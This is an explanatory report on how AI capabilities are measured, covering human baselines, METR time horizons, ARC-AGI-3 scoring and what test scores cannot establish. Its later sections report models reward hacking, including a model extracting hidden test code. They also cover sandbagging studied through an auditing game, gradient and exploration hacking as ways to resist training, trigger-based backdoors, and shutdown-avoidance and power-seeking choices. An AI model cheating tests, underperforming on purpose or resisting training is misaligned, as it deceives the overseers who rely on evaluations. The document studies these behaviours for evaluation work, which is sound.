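Testers should choose whom to recruit based on the claim they are testing. A company that wants to know whether a model can do its contractors' work should test contractors. Testers who want to know whether a model's advice is as good as an expert's need experts, as in the virology test. If the claim is that people find a puzzle easy without training, testers can recruit members of the public.

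Two well-known human baselines differ greatly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed professionals on software tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the foundation tested members of the public on unfamiliar puzzle games, which it calls environments.

| Choice | METR's software tasks | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
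| **People** | Professionals with about five years' experience on average | Members of the public |
| **Number** | Typically about four attempts per task | Ten people per environment |
| **Instructions** | Generally the same as the model's | None specific to the task |
| **Time** | Up to 8 hours of paid work per task | 30 minutes, with a prompt to finish at 20 |
| **Pay** | Bonuses for success and for beating other people's times | $115 to $140 a session, plus $5 for each environment solved |
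| **Figure used** | Average time of successful attempts | Number of actions by a middling successful player |

A baseline needs enough people as well as enough tasks. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±11 points with ten people and about ±5 with 40. Adding tasks does not remove this error, because an unusually strong group of ten will do well however many tasks they attempt.

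Practice matters most on short tasks. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A few practice tasks would probably have cut the time spent on these steps without improving anyone's programming skill.

Testers also have to decide which tools to allow, and check that people use no others. METR recorded people's screens and audio, partly to catch anyone who used a forbidden AI tool. But it allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, a set of seven long machine-learning tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores.

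Pay affects how hard people try. METR's bonuses gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or to give up on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more. Some of the ARC Prize Foundation's participants also rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones. The foundation excluded their sessions, which probably made the human baseline stronger, but including them would have understated what people can do when they try. Tests can also understate what models can do, and testers call the work of preventing this elicitation.

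The tester then has to choose which figure to report. Suppose five people answer true-or-false questions, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting any question right. Their average score is 60%. If they submit the majority's answer, they score 68%. If a question counts as solved when at least one of the five gets it right, they score 99%. Real people tend to fail on the same questions, so the gaps would be smaller, but a tester could still call any of these figures "human performance". The average is the natural comparison for a model that gets one attempt. The 99% figure is a fair comparison only for a model that also gets five attempts and has somebody to pick out the correct one.

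### Reporting the baseline

Published evaluations often don't report these choices. *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed more than a hundred human baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), credits this review with identifying one fault, which is that developers claim a model scored "above human average" without defining the expertise of the people it beat.

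STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A developer that uses a human baseline should:

- describe the people and how it recruited them
- give statistics on their performance and explain how their test differed from the model's
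- describe how it got them to perform well.

Under STREAM, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and should provide and explain another comparison. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet it with a poor baseline, but readers would have the information to see that it was poor.

### Human time as a unit

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. AISI's time horizons are based on the same idea, but use a success rate of 80% instead of the 50% in METR's main figure.

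The first step is to give each task a length t, the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. For three people who took 10, 20 and 80 minutes, this is the cube root of 10 × 20 × 80, or about 25 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 37 minutes, because the slowest person has more influence on it.

The model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the task's length:

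p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fitting procedure estimates two numbers for each model. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6. The curve gives it a 77% chance on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

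A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

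#### Collecting the times

The original study used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Most of those hours went on the longer tasks, where 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At the $50 to $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its productivity trials, the attempts would cost roughly $126,000 to $379,000. METR may have paid different rates for these baselines, but even the lower figure is three times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on 21,730 agent runs.

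METR drops people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Many people failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption. But the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up, so dropping their attempts makes a hard task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues think this problem is worst for the longest tasks, so results on those tasks may make models look less capable than they are.

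Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to people and got a horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR was paying people for up to eight hours a task. The bonus scheme caused many of the failures, so they reject the literal reading that models were about to overtake professionals.

The times also depend on how well people know the code. In a small experiment, METR asked its contractors to fix real faults in one of its own projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

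If contractors were ten times slower than maintainers on every task, using maintainers' times would divide every horizon by ten but leave the growth rate unchanged, because the formula contains only the ratio of h to t. An error that varies with task length does change the growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues used estimated times for SWE-bench Verified, horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for recent models. They suspect the difference arose partly because the estimates were too low for the easiest repairs.

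#### The longest tasks

The longest tasks are a weak point because most of their human times are estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of these 31. Its estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR calculated that interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it does not cover errors in the human times. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

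Measuring the missing times would be expensive. For a task that takes a month, or 167 working hours, four attempts would take 668 hours and cost about $33,000 to $100,000 at METR's trial rates. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the original study, four successes would cost about twice as much.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. For a task like this, the tester needs people to judge the work as well as people to do the task while being timed.

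#### Whether human time measures difficulty

Time horizons are informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted success on held-out tasks better.

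Their curve rises steadily for most task lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, the time people take poorly predicts how hard a model will find a task. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find human time a strong predictor over the whole range. However, they assume that the human times are accurate, although METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those in the current set, which nobody can detect until such tasks exist.

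Human time predicts model success less well in some other fields. METR found only a weak link between the two on tasks that involved understanding video. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 essay, points out that AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, but can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

### ARC-AGI-3

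ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a test taker learns something new. Each environment is a game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, which combine its rules in increasingly difficult ways.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, its score for the level is

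(h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed, so a model that finishes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%.

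#### The human standard

The ARC Prize Foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate environments. It considered an environment for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that at least two people completed each one, though for many environments six or more did.

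The number h comes from people's first attempts. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the middle person's count (or the higher of the middle two counts). People who got stuck earlier don't affect the baseline for later levels. An average member of the public would therefore probably score well below 100%.

#### Early exploration programs

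The foundation held a preview competition in July and August 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it made fewer moves that did nothing. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the game states it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both tried as many actions as possible to find a winning sequence.

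The preview's rules suited this approach. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a scoring system that ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. In official tests of the full benchmark, a model has to stop after five times as many actions as the human baseline, so it gets 250 actions on a level that takes a person 50.

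The foundation also tested each new level with random play, and aimed to accept only levels that a random player would win at most once in 10,000 attempts. It was more lenient with opening levels, which are meant to be easy. A random player wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

#### Scores from March to September 2026

The leading models scored close to zero when the full benchmark came out in March 2026. The table's July and September figures come from two of the foundation's later posts, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

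| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March scores were lower than those of the exploration programs, but the programs played different games under more generous rules, so this does not show that the programs were better.

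These percentages are not shares of games solved. If every game had five levels, a model could score about 0.5% by completing only the first level of 4 of the 55 games in the official test, using as many actions as the human baseline. A score of 62.7% could come from a model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that never finished the last level of any game but nearly matched the baseline on the first four. To improve, the first model would need to explore more efficiently, and the second would need to solve harder problems.

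#### Two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra got both of its scores on the same day, so the difference between them does not reflect progress over time. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context window.

Context is a particular problem in this benchmark because every turn adds a grid of 4,096 cells. A person remembers what happened on the last level without help. A harness that keeps the useful parts of a game's history gives the model something similar, so 99.9% is arguably the fairer comparison with people. However, a harness can also contain its designers' solutions to a particular test.

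The foundation saw this before the launch, when it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tried the harnesses on the other public games. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke University, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness that helps with particular games should produce uneven results like these. Astra's score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for such failures, so its harness evidently helped with far more than a few familiar games.

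OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had artificial general intelligence. The two statements are compatible. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed almost as few actions as successful first-time players. The score ignores the computation between actions, so this doesn't show that Astra needed as little thought. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can reason for as long as it likes without lowering its score, whereas the people had 30 minutes.

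Outside researchers can't easily check such results because the official games are secret. *Schema* (2026) therefore evaluates its agent on all 25 public games. The foundation does not consider scores on the public games a measure of progress, because those games are easier and anyone can design a system around them.

### Normalised scores

ARC-AGI-3 expresses a model's performance as a fraction of a human standard. Testers can do the same with an ordinary test score, but they also have to allow for points that a trivial program could get. The usual formula is

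normalised score = (model − floor)/(human − floor)

where the floor is the score of a program such as one that does nothing or guesses. Zero means that the model did no better than the program, and 100% means that it matched the people.

Suppose a model scores 70, people score 90 and a simple program scores 40. The normalised score is (70 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 60%. If the tester instead uses a program that does nothing and scores 10, the normalised score rises to (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 75%, although the scores of the model and the people haven't changed. A developer that wants its model to look close to human level therefore has a reason to choose a weak program as the baseline.

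The choice of people matters just as much. With a floor of 40, the same model gets a normalised score of 86% against novices who score 75 and 55% against experts who score 95. Sampling error in the human score also affects the normalised score. If a human score of 90 came from ten people and has an interval of ±11 points, the normalised score could be anywhere from 50% (against a perfect human score of 100) to 77% (against a score of 79), even if the model's score and the floor were exact.

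Normalising does not change how models rank on a single test, because it applies the same calculation to every model's score, but it can change how they rank on an average of several tests. On a test where people score 50 points above the floor, one extra point for a model adds 2 percentage points to its normalised score. On a test where people score only 10 points above the floor, it adds 10. The test on which people outscore a trivial program by the least therefore has the most influence on the average.

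The result can also be negative. On τ-bench's airline tasks, doing nothing scored 38% and the GPT-4o agent scored 35%, so the agent's result would be below zero for any human score above 38%. Tests like this need a better scorer before a human comparison is worth making. Publishing all three raw scores is safest, because readers can then try a different floor.

### Fair comparisons

A performance gap between a model and people can come from the test conditions as well as from a difference in ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should make these comparisons "species-fair". They can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

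In vision, for example, people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, while an image classifier receives the whole picture in equal detail. A tester could blur parts of the picture for the classifier or show people the picture very briefly. If the gap between their scores disappeared, the original result would be poor evidence that people and the classifier recognise objects differently.

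#### Instructions and practice

Andrew Lampinen identifies a clear case of unequal preparation in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* Earlier researchers had compared people and language models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The test taker has to work out that "are" goes with "keys", despite the nouns in between. People seemed to handle the hardest sentences more reliably than the models.

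In the original comparison, the people had received instructions and training but the models had not, so the results partly measured the benefit of practice. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt containing much less material than the human training. The models then did better than the people had, and could handle sentences more deeply nested than any in the human test. When he reanalysed the earlier data, he found that people might have been no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

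Practice can also favour the model. The people who tried ARC-AGI-3 had never seen its games, but a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the name of the test. The foundation therefore made the official ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, but a tester who has only API access cannot check what a model was trained on.

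#### Extra demands

A test can require skills besides the one it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements *task demands*. For example, a small child may understand a story but fail to answer a complicated question about it.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in 2024 that the same problem affects language models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, they tested grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning with more and less demanding methods. To test grammar, a researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is correct, but the model must then also understand the question and express a judgement. It is less demanding to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models did worse with the more demanding methods, and the difference was largest for models that were smaller or had less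 training.

An unnecessarily demanding test can therefore hide an ability that a small model has and exaggerate a large model's advantage. Outsiders often cannot use the less demanding method because it requires token probabilities, which most APIs do not provide.

A test's format can make different demands on people and models. On ARC-AGI-3, people look at coloured pictures, while a model may receive the same grid as thousands of numbers. The foundation says the format is not what limits models, because they can solve some games in that format with the right harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning. The foundation's evidence shows that models can read the format, but a harness may have helped partly by making the grids easier to interpret.

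#### Memory, speed and motivation

Some differences between people and models can't be evened out without favouring one side. A model can keep an exact copy of everything that fits in its context, while a person forgets details but can remember the gist of a whole day. A model may write a program in one go that takes a person several drafts. People get tired and bored, and work harder for a bonus. Models don't need to be paid, but they may stop early or refuse the task.

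The right test conditions depend on the claim. To compare the abilities of people and models, the tester should remove as many irrelevant obstacles as possible for both, such as confusing instructions for people and a harness that loses the model's notes. To find out whether a model can replace a worker, the tester should keep the ordinary conditions of the job, because a contractor's tiredness and a model's poor memory both matter to an employer choosing between them.

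### Testing people with AI

All of these comparisons treat people and models as rivals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that testers should more often measure what people achieve with a model's help. One of their reasons is that technologies that make workers more productive can raise wages and employment, while those that replace workers can lower them. Kulveit and colleagues think benchmarks steer AI research, so contests between models and people encourage developers to build replacements. Benchmarks plausibly influence what developers work on, but nobody has tested the predicted effect on jobs and wages.

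Most benchmarks reward a confident final answer and give a model little credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping its user learn, although these matter a great deal when somebody has to work with it. Dangerous uses also often involve a person and a model together, so testing the model alone could greatly underestimate the risk.

Kulveit and colleagues cite mixed results for teams of people and AI. Woelfle and colleagues found that people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. But Schmutz and colleagues found that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust.

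To learn whether people and a model do better together than apart, a tester needs scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together. Suppose people score 60, the model scores 70 and people with the model score 65. A trial that compared only people with and without AI would show a gain of 5 points, although the model would have done better alone. If people with the model scored 80, each would be adding something the other lacked. As in the first example, novices using models in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues often scored lower than the models alone.

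Kulveit and colleagues still want models tested alone where the job requires it. A self-driving car, for example, has to drive safely without help, even though it shares the road with people and may have human supervisors. They also propose that researchers share test platforms and hire participants through commercial services, as clinical trials do, to make testing people cheaper. Existing methods from human–computer interaction research would help, but many rely on questionnaires or trained observers, which are impractical for a leaderboard with hundreds of entries.

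The group working without AI may become the hardest to recruit, a problem METR already had in its second trial with software developers. The people who still agree to work without AI may be those who gain least from it, and their scores would then be a poor guide to how other professionals perform unaided.

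## What test scores cannot establish

A score records what a test taker did on particular tasks under particular conditions. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model can do a job, whether it will ever cause a certain kind of harm, or what it is trying to achieve. To answer these questions from a score, they have to assume something the score does not show.

### From "passed" to "has the ability"

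A model can pass the login task without being able to repair login programs. It might find the unit tests and write code that satisfies only those tests. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. The model might also remember the repair from its training data or find it online during the test, which testers call contamination.

#### Reward hacking

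Excluding successes that came from reward hacking can halve a result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had reward hacked in some of its successes, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

METR (2026) had more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

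| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discarded those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success and 62.5% if the tester discards the 20 tasks. A tester who counts cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, although it may have cheated only because cheating was easier. A tester who counts it as success assumes that the model could have solved them all honestly. A tester who discards the tasks assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the other 80.

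The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is so wide because METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This conclusion is not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

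Cheating can also be evidence of a model's skill, since uncovering a hidden test can be difficult, and of its propensities when the task forbids it. But METR believes that the harness's prompts and the task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate, like a score, applies to the conditions under which it was measured.

#### Reviewing transcripts

Testers can catch much of this cheating by reading the transcripts. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check them and decide which scores to change. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. OpenAI recommends that reports explain which successes the reviewers disqualified, why they did so and how much the result depends on their judgement.

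Reviewers can miss cheating. If a model cheats in 100 runs and reviewers catch 80, the other 20 still count as successes. Testers can estimate how many they have missed by closely reading a random sample of the runs that nobody flagged. They may still disagree about what counts as cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids, but a task's instructions may not specify whether a strategy is allowed.

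#### Contamination

Transcripts are less useful for detecting contamination, because an agent that remembers a repair can open the right files, edit them and run the tests, just like an agent that has worked the repair out.

The effect on the score is easy to calculate if the tester knows how many answers the model remembers. If the model remembers a fraction c of the answers and can solve a fraction a of the remaining tasks, its score is

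c + (1 − c)a

A model that scores 60% and remembers 20% of the answers can solve only half of the other tasks. Testers rarely know how many answers a model remembers, but they can estimate the effect by writing new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the old and new tasks.

OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. For example, a model that can name the faulty file without seeing the code has probably been exposed to the task already. A model that cannot reproduce such details may still have learned from the task, because models can absorb information from a text without being able to recite it.

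Even if a task is too new for an agent to remember, the agent may find the answer in the test environment. OpenAI mentions hidden answer files and project histories that contain the original repair.

### From "failed" to "lacks the ability"

A model that can do a task may still fail it because the harness or budget was inadequate, or because the model was sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that sandbagging need not originate with the model. A developer might deliberately train a model to fail tests of dangerous abilities, or might try to remove a dangerous ability and only hide it.

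#### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested whether evaluators can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests. It had the models' results and, for comparison, a weaker model known not to sandbag.

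In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then classified two of the five correctly.

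Five models are too few to show that these methods are worse than guessing, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. But the result is strong evidence that the methods were not reliable against this red team, because a method that was right 90% of the time would get two or fewer right in less than 1% of such games.

The probes worked better than the methods that used only inputs and outputs. They correctly indicated that one model was sandbagging on many of the tests, but they also gave false alarms for normal models. The blue team found the results hard to trust because it had no good way to validate them.

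#### Training the model to do its best

The most useful method was to train each model on correct answers to the test's own questions. A single correct demonstration restored every sandbagging model's full performance. However, the training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because the score after training is the relevant one whatever caused the earlier failure. But someone deciding whether to trust the model also needs to know whether it failed on purpose. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove sandbagging, while researchers look for better ways to detect it.

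In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger explains that training on demonstrations should work because it adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated answers more likely, whatever the model would otherwise have chosen. To resist, a model would have to influence how the training changes it, which Hubinger calls *gradient hacking*. He thinks this is hard enough that testers can probably trust evaluations that use this training until models are well beyond human ability, except where a model can do something like edit its own weights.

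People cannot always supply demonstrations. For example, they may be able to recognise a good solution to a research problem but not write one. They can instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good attempts. But if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. Deliberately avoiding good attempts to stop the training from working is called *exploration hacking*.

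Hubinger suggests training the model on weak human demonstrations first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This could work if the model cannot identify which tasks people can demonstrate. Otherwise, it could cooperate on those tasks and hold back on the rest.

The auditing game supports the case for demonstrations, but only for fairly simple sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. A model that reasons openly about underperforming might be easier to catch, though. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same version of Llama, and the tests had clear correct answers. A months-long project with no agreed solution would be much harder to demonstrate.

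### From "never seen" to "never happens"

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without ever deleting a customer's files. If it has a chance p of deleting them on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 deletions. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test results alone do not rule out 0.3%.

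Testing enough to rule out very rare failures is expensive. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10 million, a tester would need 30 million runs without a failure. At $2.40 a run, the price in the earlier agent example, that would cost $72 million. Short questions at 1.2 cents each would cost $360,000.

The bound also depends on several assumptions about the test:

- **The scorer catches every failure.** If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%.
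- **The runs are independent.** If the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the agent either always or never deletes files on a given task, the tester has only 100 independent results. The bound is then about 3%.
- **The test resembles real use.** If the agent deletes files only when a disk is full, and no test includes a full disk, the number of clean runs is irrelevant.

#### Forecasting from near misses

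Recording only whether each answer was harmful doesn't show how likely the model was to give a harmful one. Suppose a tester asks two questions about making a poison, and the model refuses both. With repeated asking, the model might answer one of them once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this rate a query's *elicitation probability*. A tester can measure it by asking repeatedly, or calculate the probability of a particular answer from token probabilities.

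Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise predictably as the set grows. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. For large n, they assume that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the riskiest queries in the test.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−3, and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−2. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 3 to 2, ignoring the minus sign. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, it will be 1.33 for one query in 10,000 and 0.89 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−0.89, or about 13%, although no query in the test exceeded 1%. This example uses only two points,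 whereas Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values.

They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest ones, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

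The method also forecast fairly accurately how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. In this experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt instead of the user's request. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

Rare failures can be a serious problem even if no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found that this combined risk could be high in their experiments.

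The forecasts covered sets of queries at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. They depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest. They also assume that future queries will resemble those in the test, but attackers learn from their failures and change their approach.

Measuring elicitation probabilities can also take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes little computation with token probabilities, but most APIs don't provide them. To measure how often full answers contained any useful instructions, they had to generate at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total.

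#### Reaching rare events in stages

A tester can also estimate how often a rare event happens by working through a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power.

Suppose a tester runs 100 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers exceed 2,000 tokens. The tester makes small changes to the prompts behind those answers until there are 100 prompts that all produce more than 2,000 tokens. Of these, a tenth produce more than 5,000. The tester repeats the process from there, and 20 of the next 100 prompts produce more than 10,000. The estimated chance that a random prompt produces more than 10,000 tokens is

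0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 0.2%. The changes have to follow a statistical rule that keeps the prompts representative of all the random prompts that pass each threshold. Otherwise the tester would find long answers without learning how common they are, which is a weakness of ordinary searches for a model's failures.

Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 runs, using only the inputs and outputs of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often real users get very long answers. The method also requires a behaviour that varies by degree, as answer length does. An agent either deletes the files or does not, so a tester would need some measure of how close it came to deleting them.

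Testers with access to a model's internals can use another approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes using steering to create an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers more often. The tester samples answers from this version and corrects for the difference in how often the two versions give each answer. For example, an answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. If harmful answers were that rare, 500 samples from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing even one.

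All of these methods make more specific assumptions about unseen failures, for instance that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern, rather than assuming that such failures do not happen. This is an improvement because testers can check the pattern on larger samples. But the methods do not help when a failure has a trigger that never appears in the test, such as the year 2024 in the earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues.

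### From "behaves well here" to "has the right aims"

Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

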